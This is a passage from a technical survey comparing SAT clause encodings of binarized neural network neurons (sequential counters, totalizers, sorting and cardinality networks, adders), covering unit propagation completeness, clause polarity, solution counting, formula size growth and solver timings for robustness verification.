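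The proof for cardinality networks covers a constraint that must hold. In a neuron's network, each comparator has clauses in both directions, so the inputs determine all the auxiliary variables, and each assignment to the inputs has exactly one solution.

The paper describes its encoding as linear in the size of the BNN. This treats log² k as a constant, although the threshold k usually grows with the fan-in. A layer of m neurons with n inputs each needs O(mn log² n) clauses if the thresholds are near n/2. The difference is small for the networks in the experiments, which have at most 200 neurons in a layer. The program generated the formula for every model in a minute or less.

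### The designs side by side

The next table shows how each encoding grows and how large it is for one neuron with 256 inputs and a threshold of 128. The sizes include both directions and count v as a variable. The totalizer with a cut-off computes only the root output that the neuron uses, and the cardinality network uses blocks of 128.

| Encoding | Variables | Clauses | Variables / clauses for 128 of 256 | Partial results that later steps reuse |
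|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter | O(nk) | O(nk) | 16,512 / 65,791 | counts of the first i literals |
| Totalizer | O(n log n) | O(n²) | 2,048 / 69,376 | counts of separate groups |
| Totalizer, cut off at k | O(n log k) | O(nk) | 1,793 / 36,353 | the same counts, up to k |
| Modulo totalizer | O(n log n) | O(n√n) | depends on the modulus | quotients and remainders of group counts |
| Sorting network | O(n log² n) | O(n log² n) | 7,678 / 23,034 | sorted parts of the list |
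| Cardinality network | O(n log² k) | O(n log² k) | 7,036 / 21,108 | the first k values of sorted parts |
| Parallel counter | O(n) | O(n) | about 510 / 3,500 | binary digits of group counts |

Sinz's binary parallel counter is by far the smallest, but unit propagation can deduce much less from it. According to Krapivin and colleagues, the smallest known encoding for large k that lets unit propagation find every forced literal has O(n log k) clauses and variables. This encoding replaces odd-even merge sort with the AKS sorting network, whose constant factor is so large that the encoding is mainly of theoretical interest.

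Krapivin and colleagues also found a new encoding of "at most k" with about 4n clauses and very few auxiliary variables. It uses ideas from hash tables to place the literals in a grid, compress the grid into a smaller one, and enforce the limit there. The encoding saves clauses only when k is small relative to n, so it could help with a limit on changed pixels, but not with a neuron whose threshold is near n/2. Like the parallel counter, it is compact but loses some unit propagation.

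## What can the solver deduce from the clauses, and which clauses can be left out?

Two encodings of a neuron can allow the same combinations of inputs and outputs but differ in how much unit propagation can deduce from them, as the sequential and parallel counters do.

An encoding is propagation complete if unit propagation finds every literal that the encoded constraint forces. Krapivin and colleagues define this to mean that if some literals of the constraint's own variables are assumed true and the constraint then forces another literal of those variables, unit propagation derives that literal or a contradiction. Many papers call this property arc consistency. For a neuron, the constraint's own variables are its inputs and its output v. Solvers also guess values for auxiliary variables, and the definition does not cover what follows from those guesses.

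### The four inferences

A neuron v ↔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ k) allows four inferences:

| What the solver knows | What follows | For "at least 3 of 5" |
|---|---|---|
| k literals are true | v is true | after three true literals |
| n − k + 1 literals are false | v is false | after three false literals |
| v is true and n − k literals are false | all other literals are true | after two false literals |
| v is false and k − 1 literals are true | all other literals are false | after two true literals |

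Yang and colleagues list them as the rules of a solver that handles neurons without clauses.

The solver can make no other deductions. While v is unknown, no input is forced, because v can take whatever value the inputs give it. Once v is true, an open literal has to be true only if n − k literals are already false, since another false one would leave fewer than k true. The same reasoning, with true and false swapped, applies when v is false.

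The direct encoding, without auxiliary variables, is complete because it makes each of these inferences in a single step.

### Why the sequential counter finds them all

The proof for the sequential counter follows true and false values through the grid of cells r(i, j), where r(i, j) means that at least j of the first i literals are true.

Suppose k literals are true. "At least 0" is always true, so the first true literal makes a cell in the top row true. The count never falls, so unit propagation makes the later cells in that row true as well. The next true literal then makes a cell in the row below true, and so on. The k-th true literal makes a cell in the bottom row true, and propagation along that row makes v true.

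The cells below the main diagonal are false from the start. Each literal raises the count by at most one, so a false cell makes the next cell on its diagonal false. Each false literal shifts this chain of false cells up by one row, and after n − k + 1 false literals the chain ends at v.

If v is known, values propagate to an open literal from both ends. Suppose v is true, n − k literals are false, and a of those come before the open literal lₚ. Then at most p − 1 − a of the literals before lₚ are true, so r(p−1, p−a) is false. Going back from v, each false literal leaves the required count unchanged and every other literal lowers it by one, so r(p, p−a) is true. The count must therefore rise at lₚ, which requires lₚ to be true.

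The last inference works the same way. Suppose v is false and l₁ and l₄ are true in "at least 3 of 5". Then l₁ makes r(1, 1) true. Since v is r(5, 3), r(4, 3) is also false. Because l₄ is true, r(3, 2) must be false, and so must r(2, 2). A true l₂ would raise the count from 1 to 2 and make r(2, 2) true, so l₂ is false. Unit propagation likewise sets l₃ and l₅ to false.

This argument uses all four kinds of clauses. It doesn't use the cells that pruning removes, so the pruned counter is also complete.

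Totalizers are also complete, and the argument is similar except that the values move up and down a tree. Eén and Sörensson proved completeness for sorting networks from general properties of sorting, and Asín and colleagues proved it by induction for their cardinality networks. With three clauses per comparator, cardinality networks propagate completely for either an upper limit or a lower limit, depending on which three are used. With all six, they do so for both, as encoding a neuron requires.

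The parallel counter, the modulo totalizer and the grid encodings by Krapivin and colleagues are not complete. The number of extra clauses needed for completeness depends on the constraint. "At most one of n" needs few or none, since Krapivin and colleagues found a complete encoding with about 2n + 2√(2n) clauses, close to their lower bound for any encoding. For "at most 5" and very large n, the smallest known complete encoding has about 6n clauses, while the smallest known encoding of any kind has about 2n. Krapivin and colleagues also doubt that completeness is essential for speed.

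### The connection to monotone circuits

The inferences from inputs to output work for every monotone circuit (one built only from AND and OR gates), not just for circuits that count. An AND gate is 0 if any of its inputs is 0, and an OR gate is 0 if all of its inputs are 0. When each gate is encoded as clauses, unit propagation can apply these two rules. If the false inputs alone are enough to make the output 0, zeros therefore spread from gate to gate until they reach the output. True values spread in the same way, with AND and OR swapped.

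Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues (2009) proved in *Circuit Complexity and Decompositions of Global Constraints* that unit propagation can detect every violation of a constraint from a polynomial number of clauses if and only if a monotone circuit of polynomial size can detect them. They convert the clauses into a circuit by building one layer of gates for each round of unit propagation.

The equivalence also holds for finding every forced literal. If a set of clauses detects violations, an encoder can copy the set once for each literal and assume a different literal in each copy. If a copy detects a violation, an extra clause rules out its literal. For n literals, this makes the formula about n times larger. Counters and sorting networks don't need the copies, because their clauses already propagate from the output back to the inputs.

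Negations inside the circuit can spoil all this. Bessiere and colleagues give the example

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

which is just a complicated way of writing x₁. If x₁ is false, the output must be false. But the first OR gate now equals x₂ and the second equals ¬x₂, so unit propagation can't set either of them and the output stays open. The parallel counter has the same weakness. The sum bit of a full adder is true for one true input, false for two and true again for three, and no monotone circuit can compute such a function.

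Some constraints, such as ALLDIFFERENT, which requires a set of variables to take different values, have no small complete encoding. Checking ALLDIFFERENT amounts to matching variables with values, and Razborov proved in 1985 that monotone circuits for this kind of matching must be larger than any polynomial. Neurons do have small complete encodings, because a sorting network is small and consists of AND and OR gates. Conversely, an encoding can lead to a smaller circuit. Krapivin and colleagues turned their encoding of "at most one" into a monotone circuit for "at least two" that is smaller than the previous best, known since 1976.

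### Two neurons at once

Completeness for each neuron says little about a whole layer. Take two neurons with the same three inputs and opposite weights:

v₁ ↔ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2)

v₂ ↔ (¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 2)

Neurons v₁ and v₂ can't both be on, since that would take two true inputs and two false ones, and there are only three inputs. Each xᵢ + ¬xᵢ equals 1, so adding the two neurons' inequalities gives 3 ≥ 4, a contradiction. But if the solver sets v₁ and v₂ to true, unit propagation finds nothing, because each inequality allows one false literal and neither has any yet.

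The solver has to guess a value, say x₁ true. Then v₂ forces x₂ and x₃ to be false, which contradicts v₁. The solver learns that x₁ is false. Now v₁ forces x₂ and x₃ to be true, which contradicts v₂. One guess is enough here only because the neurons are so small.

With 101 inputs and thresholds of 51, adding the constraints still gives a contradiction in one line, 101 ≥ 102. Unit propagation does nothing until 50 inputs have the same value. A solver that guesses only inputs and learns no clauses would therefore have to try at least 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Testing single literals in advance (assuming one, propagating, and checking for a contradiction) solves the case with three inputs but fails with five.

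Learned clauses over auxiliary variables can avoid this explosion. Suppose both neurons use sequential counters that read the inputs in the same order. "At least j of the first i inputs are true" and "at least i − j + 1 of the first i inputs are false" can't both hold, and a clause over two auxiliary variables can express this. Each such clause follows in a few steps from those for the first i − 1 inputs. For 101 inputs there are 2,601 of these clauses, one for each cell of the pruned counter, and the last one rules out v₁ and v₂ both being true, so a short proof exists. The solver isn't guaranteed to find it, though, and the cells no longer pair up this way if the two counters read the inputs in different orders.

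Trained networks rarely contain exact opposites, but a robustness query has the same gap between its distance limit and the first layer. Suppose a neuron takes 784 binary pixels as input and has a threshold of 392, and 400 pixels of the original image agree with its weights. If at most five pixels may change, at least 395 still agree, so the neuron must be on. Unit propagation can't derive this at the start of the search, because it needs 392 literals already set to true and every pixel is still unassigned. An encoder can do this subtraction for every neuron in the first layer and replace the clauses of each neuron it settles with a single literal.

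Such bounds are harder to find deeper in the network. The solver can't deduce the output of a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 until 50 of its literals are true or 51 are false. If it guesses the output instead, it can't deduce any of the inputs until about half of them are known. A guess about one pixel or one class score therefore usually leads to no deductions past the first wide layer. In a deep network, a contradiction may be several layers away, and the solver has to reach it through more guesses and learned clauses.

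A cleverer encoding can't close the gap in general. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* translates CNF formulas into BNNs with one neuron per clause, much as Goyal and Dutta do. Now set all the clause neurons to true. If propagation were complete for the layer as a whole, it would report a contradiction exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. An efficient way of writing such clauses for every layer would thus solve SAT in polynomial time, which would mean P = NP. (The clause neuron in the paper has a small slip. It adds m to the sum of its m inputs, so the total is never negative and the neuron is always on. Adding m − 1 fixes it.)

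### When half the clauses are enough

Encoders often write only one of the two implications that define a new variable, following a rule that Boudane and colleagues credit to Plaisted and Greenbaum. The rule depends on the variable's polarity, which is whether the rest of the formula uses it plainly, negated or both ways. If a new variable α stands for x ∨ y, and the rest of the formula contains α but never ¬α, then α → (x ∨ y) is enough. A solution might leave α false even though x is true, but we could switch α to true without breaking any clause. The complete formula therefore has a solution whenever the shortened one does.

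A neuron's encoding has two halves, v → (count ≥ k) and (count ≥ k) → v. In the sequential counter, the clauses for the first half keep the count from being too high, and those for the second keep it from being too low. The first half is enough if the rest of the formula uses only v, and the second is enough if it uses only ¬v. Sinz could drop half of the counter's clauses because of this rule.

Hidden neurons seldom need only one half of their encoding. If a neuron's output is v, an outgoing weight of +1 puts v into the next neuron's constraint and a weight of −1 puts ¬v into it, so a neuron with outgoing weights of both signs generally needs both halves. A neuron also needs both halves if any neuron it feeds into needs both, because v appears with opposite polarity in that neuron's two halves.

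Dropping the wrong half of an equivalence can produce false counterexamples. Suppose v ↔ (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2) feeds a neuron u with a weight of −1, so that u ↔ ¬v. If the formula contains only v → (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2), the solver may set x₁ and x₂ to true, v to false and u to true, although u would be false in the real network.

The end of the network is an exception. In a robustness query, the clause wrong(c) requires some class i to beat the correct class c, and it uses the comparison variables d(i, c) only plainly. Half of each comparison is therefore enough. The same turns out to be true of the whole last hidden layer if the output weights are −1 or +1. A neuron appears in d(i, c) only if classes i and c have opposite weights for it, and its literal is then true when the neuron disagrees with c. That literal is the same for every rival class, so each neuron in this layer has a single polarity. (If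 c has a weight of 0 for a neuron, this no longer works.)

| Part of a robustness query | What the formula needs |
|---|---|
| Limit on the number of changed pixels | the half that keeps the count from being too low |
| Hidden layers before the last | both halves, as a rule |
| Last hidden layer, where class c has weight −1 | v → (count ≥ k) |
| Last hidden layer, where class c has weight +1 | (count ≥ k) → v |
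| Class comparisons d(i, c) | d(i, c) → (count ≥ k) |

A network with one hidden layer therefore needs only about half of its clauses. In deeper networks the reduction is usually small, because most clauses belong to the first layer. With 784 binary pixels, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, and sequential counters with thresholds at half the fan-in, halving the number of clauses for the last hidden layer removes only about 0.4% of the total.

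Leaving out half of a definition removes two of the four inferences. With only v → (count ≥ k), the solver can still infer that v is false from false literals, and that literals are true from a true v. It can no longer infer that v is true from true literals, or infer anything about the literals from a false v. The solution may also give hidden neurons different values from those the network computes. Its input is still a counterexample, and running the network on that input gives the correct values.

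The remaining half, "if y is true, at most k literals are true", can be encoded by adding ¬y to every clause of an existing encoding, but this weakens propagation. Boudane and colleagues show this with a sequential counter for "at most one", whose auxiliary variable pᵢ means that one of the first i literals is true. Suppose x₁ and xₙ are both true, so y must be false. The clause that should make p₁ true is now (¬y ∨ p₁). Both of its literals are unassigned, so unit propagation can't infer p₁, and therefore never reaches ¬y.

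The remedy is to add ¬y only to clauses in which every literal is negative. Each clause in these encodings has at most one positive literal, so true inputs can only make further variables true, and a contradiction can appear only in an all-negative clause. If x₁ and xₙ are true, x₁ makes p₁ true, which in turn makes each later p true up to pₙ₋₁, and the clause (¬y ∨ ¬xₙ ∨ ¬pₙ₋₁) then makes y false. The counting works whether or not y is true, and only the comparison with the limit depends on y.

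Evidence is mixed on whether adding the missing half of the clauses speeds up or slows down solving. Wynn added it to sequential counters, which raises the number of clauses for "at most 49 of 100" from 5,000 to 9,947, and found very little effect on solving time. Asín and colleagues compared three clauses per comparator with six on problems derived from about 1,800 MaxSAT benchmarks, and three did better for both sorting networks and cardinality networks. Both experiments used limits that had to hold, for which either version is correct, so they provide little evidence about neurons.

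### Keeping the number of solutions right

When counting the inputs that violate a property, auxiliary variables that the inputs do not determine inflate the count, as they did with the single comparator for x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2.

The one-sided sequential counter for "at most 1 of 3" has the same defect. After pruning it has two auxiliary variables, r(1, 1) and r(2, 1), and five clauses:

- ¬x₁ ∨ r(1, 1)
- ¬r(1, 1) ∨ r(2, 1)
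- ¬x₂ ∨ r(2, 1)
- ¬r(1, 1) ∨ ¬x₂
- ¬r(2, 1) ∨ ¬x₃

Four inputs satisfy the constraint: the one with no true literal and the three with exactly one. If one literal is true, the clauses determine both auxiliary variables, r(1, 1) and r(2, 1). If no literal is true, both can be false, both can be true, or only r(2, 1) can be true. The formula therefore has six solutions for four inputs. Adding (¬r(1, 1) ∨ x₁) and (¬r(2, 1) ∨ r(1, 1) ∨ x₂) makes both variables false when no literal is true, which reduces the six solutions to four.

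The number of extra solutions grows quickly. For "at most k of n", the input with no true literal has (n − k + 1)ᵏ solutions. (Wynn prints (n − k)ᵏ, which would give two in the example instead of three.) With a limit of five changed pixels out of 784, the unchanged image has about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ solutions, although only about 2.5 × 10¹² images are within the limit. No single factor can correct the total, because the number of solutions varies between images, and an image with exactly five changed pixels has only one.

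Two-way definitions prevent this. So does projected counting, which *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* uses, because it ignores the auxiliary variables. At its default settings, the paper's tool uses an approximate counter whose estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. That guarantee doesn't cover errors in the formula itself, which could put the count off by a factor of a hundred.

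The proof that projection gives the right number requires each constraint's encoding to be equi-witnessable ("equicardinal" in the conference version of the paper), so that exactly the inputs the constraint allows extend to solutions. If an assignment satisfies every constraint, each encoding has a suitable setting of its own auxiliary variables. No two encodings share auxiliary variables, so these settings combine with the assignment to form a solution to the whole formula. Neuron outputs do appear in several constraints, but each is defined by an equivalence, so the input determines the values in the first layer, which determine those in the second, and so on to the last.

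Counting solutions projected onto the inputs also stays correct when polarity is used to drop half of v's definition. The same input assignments extend to a solution as before, because v can be switched to the value its full definition requires without changing the inputs. Plain counting can overcount, because it counts an assignment twice when v could be either true or false.

The proof as it stands doesn't cover encodings that share partial counts between neurons, like the rewritten formulas of Cheng and colleagues, because the neurons have auxiliary variables in common. If those variables have two-way definitions, the inputs determine them too, so the settings still can't conflict.

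## How large does the formula become as the network gets wider and deeper?

The size of a neuron's encoding depends on its fan-in n and its threshold k. Unless the encoder shares partial counts between neurons, each neuron has its own auxiliary variables, so a layer's size is the number of neurons times the size of one neuron's encoding, and the formula's size is the sum over all layers. The property being verified adds little by comparison. For example, a limit of five changed pixels out of 784 needs 8,564 clauses with a one-sided sequential counter, while a single neuron with all 784 pixels as input can need more than 600,000.

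### One neuron

The table gives the number of variables and clauses for three fan-ins: 25 (a 5 × 5 pixel patch), 200 (a hidden layer) and 784 (an MNIST image). Each threshold is half the fan-in, and every encoding includes both directions of implication.

| Encoding | n = 25, k = 13 | n = 200, k = 100 | n = 784, k = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter, pruned | 169 / 650 | 10,100 / 40,199 | 154,056 / 615,439 |
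| Totalizer, one root output | 94 / 500 | 1,345 / 22,689 | 6,817 / 320,961 |
| Sorting network | 276 / 828 | 5,654 / 16,962 | 34,846 / 104,538 |
| Binary adders (parallel counter) | 48 / 308 | 398 / 2,737 | 1,566 / 10,899 |

The counter's numbers follow from its k(n − k + 1) cells, and the totalizer's from a balanced tree. For the sorting network, Abío and colleagues' recursion for lists of any length gives 138, 2,827 and 17,423 comparators. Padding the 200 literals to 256 instead would raise the number of clauses from 16,962 to 23,034. The last row uses an upper limit on the number of adders in Sinz's parallel counter and leaves out the few clauses that compare the total with k.

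The sequential counter is smaller than the sorting network at 25 inputs. Somewhere between 32 and 64 inputs, the sorting network starts to need fewer clauses, and at 784 inputs the counter has almost six times as many. The adders are the smallest throughout, but they give weaker unit propagation.

For large n and k near n/2, the number of clauses is roughly

- n² for the sequential counter,
- n²/2 for the totalizer,
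- 1.5n(L² − L + 4) for the sorting network, where L = log₂ n, and
- 14n for the adders.

### Width and depth

A dense layer, in which each of m neurons reads all n inputs, therefore costs about mn²/4 counter cells and mn² clauses. For layers of widths m₀ (the input), m₁, m₂ and so on, the total number of cells is about

(m₀²m₁ + m₁²m₂ + m₂²m₃ + …)/4

Each layer adds a term, so with equal widths the formula grows linearly with depth. It grows much faster with width. Doubling every width, including the number of inputs, doubles the number of neurons in each layer and roughly quadruples the number of cells per neuron, which makes the formula about eight times as large. Eight hidden layers of 100 neurons that each read 100 inputs have 2.04 million cells, about as many as one layer of 200 neurons that each read 200 inputs, which has 2.02 million.

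Doubling a single hidden layer doubles its own cost and quadruples that of the next layer, which has to count twice as many inputs.

The totalizer's clause count also grows by a factor of about eight, and its variable count by a little over four. The other encodings grow more slowly. Sorting networks grow by a factor of about five at these sizes, and adders by about four, as does the number of weights.

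Each weight takes up one bit in the network, but the number of clauses it adds to the formula depends on the encoding and on the neuron's fan-in, n. Sequential counters need about n clauses per weight, which means 26 at a fan-in of 25 and 785 at a fan-in of 784. Over the same range, sorting networks go from 33 to 133 clauses per weight, while adders stay between 12 and 14. A network's size in memory is therefore a poor predictor of the size of its formula unless the encoding uses adders.

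The output layer usually adds little to the formula. If two classes have opposite weights for half of 100 neurons, comparing their scores means counting 50 literals, which takes 650 cells. The nine comparisons in a robustness query then take 5,850. A network with 1,000 classes would need 999 comparisons and about 650,000 cells. Comparing every pair of classes would take 499,500 comparisons, so it becomes important to encode only that the correct class loses.

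### Checking the estimate against published formulas

Narodytska and colleagues reported formula sizes for a network with 784 binary pixels, hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and ten classes. The formulas, which used sequential counters, averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses.

If every threshold is half the fan-in, the second hidden layer, with 100 neurons of 200 inputs each, would need 1,010,000 cells after pruning. The third and fourth would need 255,000 each. These three layers total 1.52 million cells, which is already close to the reported average without the first hidden layer.

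| Encoding | First hidden layer, all pixels free | Three later hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter, pruned | 123.1 million clauses | 6.0 million |
| Totalizer, one root output | 64.2 million | 3.5 million |
| Sorting network | 20.9 million | 3.0 million |
| Binary adders | 2.2 million | 0.5 million |

If every pixel could vary, the first layer alone would need ten times as many clauses as the largest formula that Narodytska and colleagues generated. Their first-layer encoding was much smaller because they let each pixel change by at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. Only a pixel close to its binarization threshold can flip under such a limit, so most of the layer's inputs were constants.

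Fixing some of the input pixels shrinks a neuron's constraint. If *a* of the fixed pixels agree with their weights and *f* pixels are free, "at least *k* of *n*" becomes "at least *k* − *a* of *f*". Suppose 734 of the 784 pixels are fixed, 370 of them agree, and the threshold is 392. The neuron then needs 22 agreements among the remaining 50 pixels, which takes 638 cells instead of 154,056. If *k* − *a* is zero or less, or greater than *f*, the neuron's output is fixed too.

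Narodytska and colleagues also began each search with only the half of the pixels that most affect the network's answer, and tried all pixels if that failed. This restriction alone can't explain the small formulas, because the first layer could still have 7.7 million cells with 392 free pixels.

Constant neurons also make the second layer smaller. If half of the 200 neurons in the first layer are constant, the fan-in of the second layer falls to 100, and the number of clauses in the three later layers falls from 6.0 million to about 3.0 million. MNIST-back-image, a variant of MNIST with photographs behind the digits, also averaged 3 million clauses, while ordinary MNIST averaged 5 million and rotated digits 7 million. The match may be a coincidence, because the paper doesn't break the sizes down by layer and says that they also depend on the thresholds. Without pruning, the grids in the three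 later layers would have 3.0 million cells, as many as the largest instance had variables.

A question that allows any five pixels to change leaves all of them free, so it doesn't shrink the first layer in this way. For such questions, *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* reduced the MNIST images to 10 × 10 pixels. Its formulas, based on cardinality networks, reached about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. For its largest architecture, with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100, complete sorting networks would need an estimated 1.2 million variables and 3.6 million clauses. Some of the questions compare the network's outputs on two inputs, which doubles the estimate to about 2.4 million variables and 7.2 million clauses. The estimate therefore has the right order of magnitude, but its ratio of clauses to variables is too high.

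### Is the formula linear in the number of weights?

Yang and colleagues give a much lower growth rate. They write that a neuron with n inputs takes O(n) variables and clauses, so m neurons take O(nm). For the full encoding, they refer to two papers, one using sequential counters and the other using cardinality networks.

For these encodings, the figure is right only if k stays fixed as n grows. With thresholds near n/2, the number of clauses grows as O(n²) for sequential counters and O(n log² n) for cardinality networks. A sequential counter for 25 inputs uses 26 clauses per input. Extrapolating linearly to 784 inputs gives about 20,000 clauses, but the actual number is 30 times higher. For sorting networks, the same extrapolation is too low by a factor of four.

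Adders need O(n) clauses for every threshold, but the 2018 architecture would still take about 2.7 million clauses with adders if all pixels were free. This supports the warning by Yang and colleagues that a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses.

### Convolutional layers

A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its fan-in is the area of the filter times the number of input channels. A 5 × 5 filter with one channel gives a fan-in of 25. The filter fits into 24 × 24 = 576 positions on an MNIST image, and the layer has one neuron for each position. Encoding all 576 neurons with sequential counters takes 374,400 clauses, fewer than for a single dense neuron connected to the whole image.

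All of these neurons share the same 25 weights, which the network stores once, and they usually share a threshold. The formula still needs 576 separate counters because each neuron counts different variables. One patch may have 20 agreements while its neighbour has 8, and a single set of auxiliary variables can't hold both counts. Weight sharing therefore doesn't reduce the number of clauses, which in this example is about 15,000 per stored weight.

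The advantage of a small fan-in shrinks as the number of channels grows. If the first layer has eight filters, a 5 × 5 filter in the second layer reads 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 values, as many as a neuron in a fairly wide dense layer, and it has 20 × 20 = 400 positions. One such filter takes about 16 million clauses with sequential counters, 6.8 million with sorting networks or 1.1 million with adders. Moving the filter two pixels at a time reduces the positions to 100 and the clauses to a quarter. With sequential counters, doubling the channels in every layer after the input multiplies the number of clauses by eight in each layer whose input and output channels both double, just as in dense networks.

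Fixed pixels simplify the formula more when neurons read local patches. A convolutional neuron in the first layer is constant if its patch contains only fixed pixels, whereas a dense neuron there reads every free pixel. If only a small region of the image may change, the encoding can omit large parts of the first layers.

Some architectures also include max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small block. Narodytska and colleagues note that a convolution with a suitable step size can simulate it. If the values are binary, max pooling is a logical OR, and a block of four values takes five clauses to encode.

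Convolutional layers need no new encoding ideas, because a convolution is a linear map. Even so, Jia and Rinard did not publish the first exact robustness results for convolutional BNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until 2020, and they used a solver that handles cardinality constraints directly instead of translating them into clauses.

### Sharing counts between neurons

Neurons in the same dense layer have the same input variables, and two neurons with random weights of −1 and +1 have matching weights on about half of them. Matching weights give the same literals, which the formula needs to count only once. Cheng and colleagues call this inter-neuron factoring.

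A factoring consists of a set I of at least two neurons and a set J of inputs, such that for every input in J, all neurons in I have the same weight. The encoder builds one counting unit for J and connects its result to every neuron in I. Without sharing, the neurons would count |I| · |J| literals in these positions. With it they count |J|, so the saving is

(|I| − 1) · |J|

Here are the weights from their example, with three neurons and six inputs:

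| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 can share the count of inputs 0 and 2, which saves two literals. Neurons 2 and 3 can share inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, which saves four. The layer then counts 12 literals instead of 18. Two factorings must not use the same input of the same neuron, because the neuron would count that input twice.

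Sharing works well with totalizers because a shared group can be a node in several trees. For two 100-input neurons with thresholds of 50 and the same weights on half of their inputs, separate totalizers need 12,290 clauses. Sharing one node over 50 literals reduces this to 9,268. Sequential counters can share only a common beginning, so the shared literals have to come first in both neurons' counters. For sorting networks, Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting the shared group once and merging the result into each neuron's list, but their first tests of sorting networks showed no benefit over their usual counting circuits.

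The saving only roughly measures how many clauses disappear. For example, a group with a single input counts towards the saving but has nothing to share, because the literal already exists.

The definition also leaves out opposite weights. With a two-sided unary count, neurons could also share counts over inputs with opposite weights, because "at least j of these 50 literals are false" is the negation of "at least 51 − j of them are true". In the example with 100 inputs, both neurons could use both halves of the tree, and only the roots would differ. That would take 6,246 clauses, about half the original number.

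Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even one factoring with the largest possible saving is NP-hard, by translating a graph problem into it. The graph has two sides, with edges only between them, and the task is to choose a group of vertices on each side so that every vertex in one group is connected to every vertex in the other and the number of edges between the groups is as large as possible. In the translation, the vertices on one side become neurons, those on the other become inputs, and each edge becomes a weight of +1. An extra neuron has a weight of +1 for every input. A factoring that includes this neuron saves exactly as many literals as there are edges between the matching groups, because the "− 1" in the formula for the saving cancels out the extra neuron.

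Approximating the best saving is probably hard too. If a polynomial-time method could get arbitrarily close to it, a randomized algorithm could solve SAT in time 2^(n^ε) for any ε > 0, where n is the size of the formula. Most researchers consider this very unlikely.

Their program therefore uses a greedy search. For each neuron, it starts from every input not yet in a factoring, looks for other neurons with the same weight on that input, and checks which other inputs also have matching weights across those neurons. It keeps the factoring with the largest saving and moves on to the next neuron. On the small example, it picks different groups from those above (neurons 1 and 2 share inputs 0, 2 and 3, and neurons 2 and 3 share 1, 4 and 5) but also saves six literals. For large layers, the program can divide the weights into blocks and search them in parallel, but it then misses groups that extend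 across blocks.

Cheng and colleagues tested factoring on 13 queries about three networks, with a time limit of 90 minutes. The solver answered seven queries without factoring and twelve with it. Factoring made the solver 2.1 to 2.5 times faster on six of the seven and slower on the other, a proof about traffic signs.

The largest network had 2,352 binary inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. All four of its queries ran out of memory on a 250 GB machine without factoring, but the solver answered each in under ten minutes with factoring. The failures are unsurprising because, with all inputs free, the network would need about 60 million clauses even with adders, and sequential counters would need more than a billion cells for the first layer alone. The paper reports solving times but not formula sizes, so it is unclear how many clauses factoring removed, though the memory results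 suggest that the reduction was substantial.

This search is shorter for convolutional layers because all filters in a layer read the same patch at each position. An encoder can look for factorings among the filters once and reuse them at every position. Two adjacent 5 × 5 patches also have 20 pixels in common, but the filter applies a different weight to each shared pixel in the second patch, so for random weights only about ten of the literals match.

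Narodytska and colleagues named sharing between constraints as a promising direction in 2018, as Abío and colleagues had done in 2013 for cardinality constraints in general. Karpiński and Piotrów (2022), in *Reusing Comparator Networks in Pseudo-Boolean Encodings*, built it into a solver for pseudo-Boolean problems. They knew of only one earlier paper on such reuse, about totalizers, so they seem to have missed the work on BNNs. When their program encodes a new constraint, it searches greedily for groups of literals that earlier sorting networks have already sorted. It then sorts only the remaining literals and merges the lists. In one of their examples, an existing network has sorted x₁ to x₅, and a new one has to sort the same five literals plus a second copy of x₅ and a carry. The program only has to sort the last two and merge them with the existing list.

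Reused lists can differ greatly in length, and merging a long list repeatedly adds unnecessary clauses, so the program merges the short lists first. This method increased the number of problems the solver finished in a set of competition benchmarks. The constraints in those benchmarks must hold, so their limits fix some of the shared outputs in advance, which helps unit propagation in every constraint that reuses them. A neuron's constraint, however, may be true or false, so its shared counts remain undetermined until the solver has assigned enough inputs.

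## Which encoding do solvers finish fastest?

No clause encoding is fastest in every published test, on BNNs or on other problems. Formula size and unit propagation both affect solving time, but neither predicts it reliably. Subercaseaux (2026) writes in the thesis proposal *SAT Encodings* that the choice of encoding routinely changes running times by several orders of magnitude. In the few direct comparisons on BNNs that include times, running times differ by only a factor of two or three.

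### Counters and cardinality networks on MNIST

Jia and Rinard ran MiniSat 2.2, a small and widely used CDCL solver, with sequential counters and with cardinality networks. They used two convolutional networks, both trained to resist changes to the pixels. For each of 40 randomly chosen MNIST images, the solver had up to an hour to decide whether a small change could alter the answer. It finished every case:

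| Network | Sequential counter, mean (median) | Cardinality network, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Small: two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 0.060 s (0.024 s) | 0.034 s (0.008 s) |
| Larger: four convolutional and three fully connected layers | 0.242 s (0.045 s) | 0.388 s (0.076 s) |

Solvers finished faster with the cardinality network encoding on the small neural network, but slower on the larger one. Jia and Rinard explain that their training method keeps thresholds low, so the growth rates of the two encodings, O(nk) and O(n log² k), are a poor guide to their actual sizes. In the larger neural network, the limits in the neurons' "at most" constraints average only 2.7.

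The formulas from earlier sections support this explanation. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 3, a pruned sequential counter needs 1,075 clauses, while a cardinality network with blocks of four needs 317 comparators, or about 1,900 clauses. If the threshold is 50, the counter needs 10,099 clauses, more than the 8,826 in a complete sorting network for 128 literals.

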